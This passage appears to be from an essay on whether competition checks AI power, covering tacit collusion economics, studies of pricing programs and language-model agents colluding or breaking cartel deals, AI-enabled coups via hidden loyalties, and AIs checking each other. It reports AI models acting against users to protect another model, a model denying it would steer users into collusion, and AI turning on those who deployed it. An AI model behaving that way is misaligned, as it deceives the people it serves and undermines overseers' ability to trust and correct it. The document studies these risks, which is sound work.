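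In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate conflict and collective action. These accounts include the feedback that makes each loss lead to another, but omit feedback that might stop the process, such as organised opposition from people who see what is happening. Strikes, elections and new laws have changed the course of earlier technologies, and the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a serious conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually become powerless without resisting. But a country whose citizens forced it to slow down would still face rivals that had not, so the opposition would have to succeed in several countries at about the same time.

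## When rivals combine or lose control of their own systems

A company or state can check a rival only if it stays independent of that rival and controls its own AI systems. Companies can give up their independence by merging, as the English East India Company and its competitor did. Outsiders can see a merger, and governments can often block it. Companies that stay separate but no longer really compete are harder to deal with.

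### How firms can collude without an agreement

Firms collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. They can do this without talking to each other, because each may expect that cutting its price would start a price war. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) worked out when that expectation is enough to keep prices high.

Suppose two firms sell identical products and can earn 100 a year between them by charging a high price, so each gets 50. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost 100 that year. But its rival then cuts its own price to cost, and neither firm earns anything afterwards. The choice depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a firm values 1 unit of next year's profit today. Charging the high price for ever is worth 50/(1 − δ), which is at least 100 if δ is 0.5 or more. If n equal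 firms share the profit, the condition for collusion is

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three firms and 0.75 for four, which is about the number of leading AI developers. A firm that could earn 10 per cent interest elsewhere has a δ of 0.91, so four such firms could collude.

Rapid innovation makes collusion harder. A firm has less to lose from a price war if a new product may soon drive it out of the market anyway. A 30 per cent chance of this each year in effect lowers δ from 0.91 to 0.64, at which two firms could still collude but four could not. But this assumes that firms take a year to respond to a price cut. If they respond within a month, the relevant figure is the monthly equivalent, 0.96, and four firms could collude again. AI developers can change their published prices overnight, though they may not notice a rival's secret discounts to large customers.

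Collusion is also easier between firms with similar costs. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 for a product that one firm makes for 2 and the other for 4. In a price war, the lower-cost firm can charge just under 4, keep all the customers and still make a profit. Because it has less to lose from a price war, the weight it must put on future profits to keep colluding (δ) is 0.67, compared with 0.5 if the firms had equal costs. If its rival's cost were above 6, the lower-cost firm would earn more from a price war than from sharing the market equally.

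Proposals to keep several AI developers at the same level so that they can check each other would also make it easier for them to collude. A cartel can gain power over others without changing any member's share. If four firms each hold 15 per cent of all power, none is close to a majority, but they have 60 per cent when they act together, for example against a law that would restrict them all. Collusion could occasionally help everyone else, though. In Abraham and colleagues' model of an AI race, the threat of retaliation, which keeps prices high in a cartel, could keep two countries careful.

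### Programs that learnt to keep prices high

Firms that let software set their prices may collude without intending to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with a simple learning program. The program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. Two such programs competed in a simulated market, each choosing among 15 prices and keeping a record of only the previous period's prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

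The programs learnt to charge high prices. Their profit above the competitive level was between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. When Calvano and colleagues took away the programs' memory, or made them give much less weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliatory price cuts kept prices high, rather than a failure to learn how to compete.

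But they learnt slowly. With typical settings, their behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 2,300 years at one price a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would wait through so much trial and error.

Language models don't need this training because they already have a good deal of information about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written. Fish and colleagues told the models to maximise long-run profit but never suggested colluding, and the models could communicate only through their prices.

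Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices and profits were lower, and GPT-4 charged an average of 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit, and the average price was 1.79.

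To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced some of a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Reasoning about price wars therefore explains part of the behaviour. A shopkeeper who used such a model might never learn that it was colluding, because GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it would lead a user into collusion.

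*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, a simulation in which firms sold identical products and the cheapest seller won every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period still kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves. But models that received only a summary of past results and revised their plans every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator would therefore have to examine how a firm set up its pricing system, as well as the model and instructions it used.

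Firms can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models set production levels for several goods and ended up splitting the market. AI developers might similarly settle into different industries and each face little competition.

### Deals that the models broke

In one test by Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin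 for the chance to take customers from both rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the most money.

These cartels were fragile, but others may not be. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Developers may be able to train their models not to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models did. But it also did worse at running the business, so a firm that chose its model by profit might prefer one that colludes.

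All of these experiments used small, simulated markets. They show that models can collude without being told to, but not how often they would in real markets, where new firms can enter and costs keep changing.

### What weaker states could get for their support

Weaker states may give up on restraining a leader and support it instead. They risk ending up like Chu, which abandoned its ally in return for Qin's promise of land and received almost none of it.

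A 2026 proposal is meant to secure better terms for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It is based on the assumption that American companies will probably be the ones to develop superintelligence, and that the United States could then outgrow everyone else. The middle powers would help the United States compete with China by supplying chips and diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies could buy the best AI on the same terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If the United States refused and China offered something better, the middle powers would change sides.

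A hypothetical example shows how much such a threat might be worth. Suppose the United States has 40 units of power, China has 25 and five middle powers have 7 each, for a total of 100. The United States needs only two of the five to hold more than half, while China needs four. If the middle powers negotiate separately, they compete to be one of the two the United States needs, and the other three may get nothing. If they negotiate as a bloc, their 35 units would give either side a majority, so both have reason to offer good terms.

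That advantage may not last. If American power doubled to 80 while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would have 57 per cent of the total and would need no partners. The middle powers' support would help it reach that position. They could still become much richer by using AI in their industries, but they would depend on American goodwill.

The proposal therefore includes a more drastic safeguard: the United States would build superintelligence that refuses to help it crush other countries. Like other AI meant to prevent a leader from attacking, this would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to judge whether a future American government could ever defeat its own AI, for example by retraining it, switching it off or bombing its data centres.

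Such a safeguard would protect other countries from attack, but the United States could still come to own most of the world's wealth. The safeguard would also require people to give up control of the most powerful AI to stop one state from abusing it. Americans might reasonably refuse, even if they had no wish to dominate anyone.

### Coups inside a company or state

A small group can take control of a country's chips and weapons without changing the country's balance of power with its rivals. But the people in charge might then be far more dangerous.

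Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI much more capable than today's could help such a group. The group could use obedient AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. Someone could also give AI a hidden loyalty. For example, the head of an AI company might order its AI workers to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually into the army's robots. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves.

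Forethought thinks the danger is greatest when one AI project is far ahead, but would remain even if several companies were equally capable. Military rivalry could increase the danger, because a government that fears a foreign enemy may deploy AI weapons before checking whom they obey.

Competition within a country could help by letting its army buy AI from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty. An army that relies on one developer has a 5 per cent chance of being completely compromised. If three developers each equip a third of the army, the chance that most of it is compromised falls to 0.7 per cent, but the chance that at least a third is compromised rises to 14 per cent. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other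 forces from intervening. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal part of the army is ready to resist.

Foreign rivals could do much less. Their spies might discover a plot, but the rivals could not easily stop it and might prefer to let a competitor fall into chaos. Attacking a nuclear power to reverse a coup would be extremely dangerous. The plotters could also threaten other countries. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the Forethought report, suggests that someone could take over the world by similar means. Strong foreign rivals might prevent that, but this would not necessarily free anyone inside the country.

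Plotters who replace people with AI have to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that relying on AI this way would make it very easy for AI with goals of its own to take power, because the plotters would have few people left to watch it. Forethought also expects that some coups might last only until the AI removed the people who ordered them.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

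Two evenly matched companies could each lose control of their AI. Some people hope that AIs from different developers would then expose or oppose each other. Suppose four developers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of building a trustworthy system. There is then a 99 per cent chance that at least one system is trustworthy, and a 76 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. Having four systems helps if a trustworthy one can stop the others, but makes things worse if a single dangerous one can cause a catastrophe before anybody reacts.

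People might still affect the outcome of a conflict between two AIs, even if they couldn't defeat either one themselves, by helping one of them, but they would need to know which one to trust. They could ask AIs to look for flaws in each other's work, or to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This should be more reliable if the AIs have unrelated designs, because they are less likely to share a mistake or to mislead the judge together.

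There are many AI models today, but they are not fully independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a group of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a group of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

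Part of this could come from faulty answer keys, since two good models might agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. People and AI are also both more likely to pick some wrong answers than others. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated job applicants. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of those left out may have been weak candidates, but the models' ratings also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

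When AIs check other AIs, shared errors can let many more mistakes through. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous mistakes and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. But if the second and third each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a mistake that the checkers before them missed, all three will miss 25 in 1,000. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves.

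A checker might also notice a problem and hide it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that eight American and Chinese models sometimes acted against their users' goals to protect another model, although nobody had told them to. *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that the models may have absorbed ideas about loyalty and survival from human writing, or that their safety training against causing harm extends too far. Both explanations could apply to models from many developers, which learn from similar text and receive similar safety training. If so, using a competitor's model as the checker wouldn't solve the problem.

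The vending-machine models, by contrast, broke deals with each other for profit. That mildly eases the worry that AIs will conspire, but a model that breaks deals with its competitors won't necessarily be honest with people. The same models could cooperate in one situation and act selfishly in another, so developers would have to test them on the kind of work they were meant to check.

AIs may also get better at keeping promises to each other. Two programs that could inspect each other's code might confirm that a deal would hold, and so cooperate where two people or governments wouldn't dare to. Their owners could use this to make treaties more reliable. But AIs that no longer obeyed their owners could use it too, and they might find it safer to divide up what people have than to fight each other over it.
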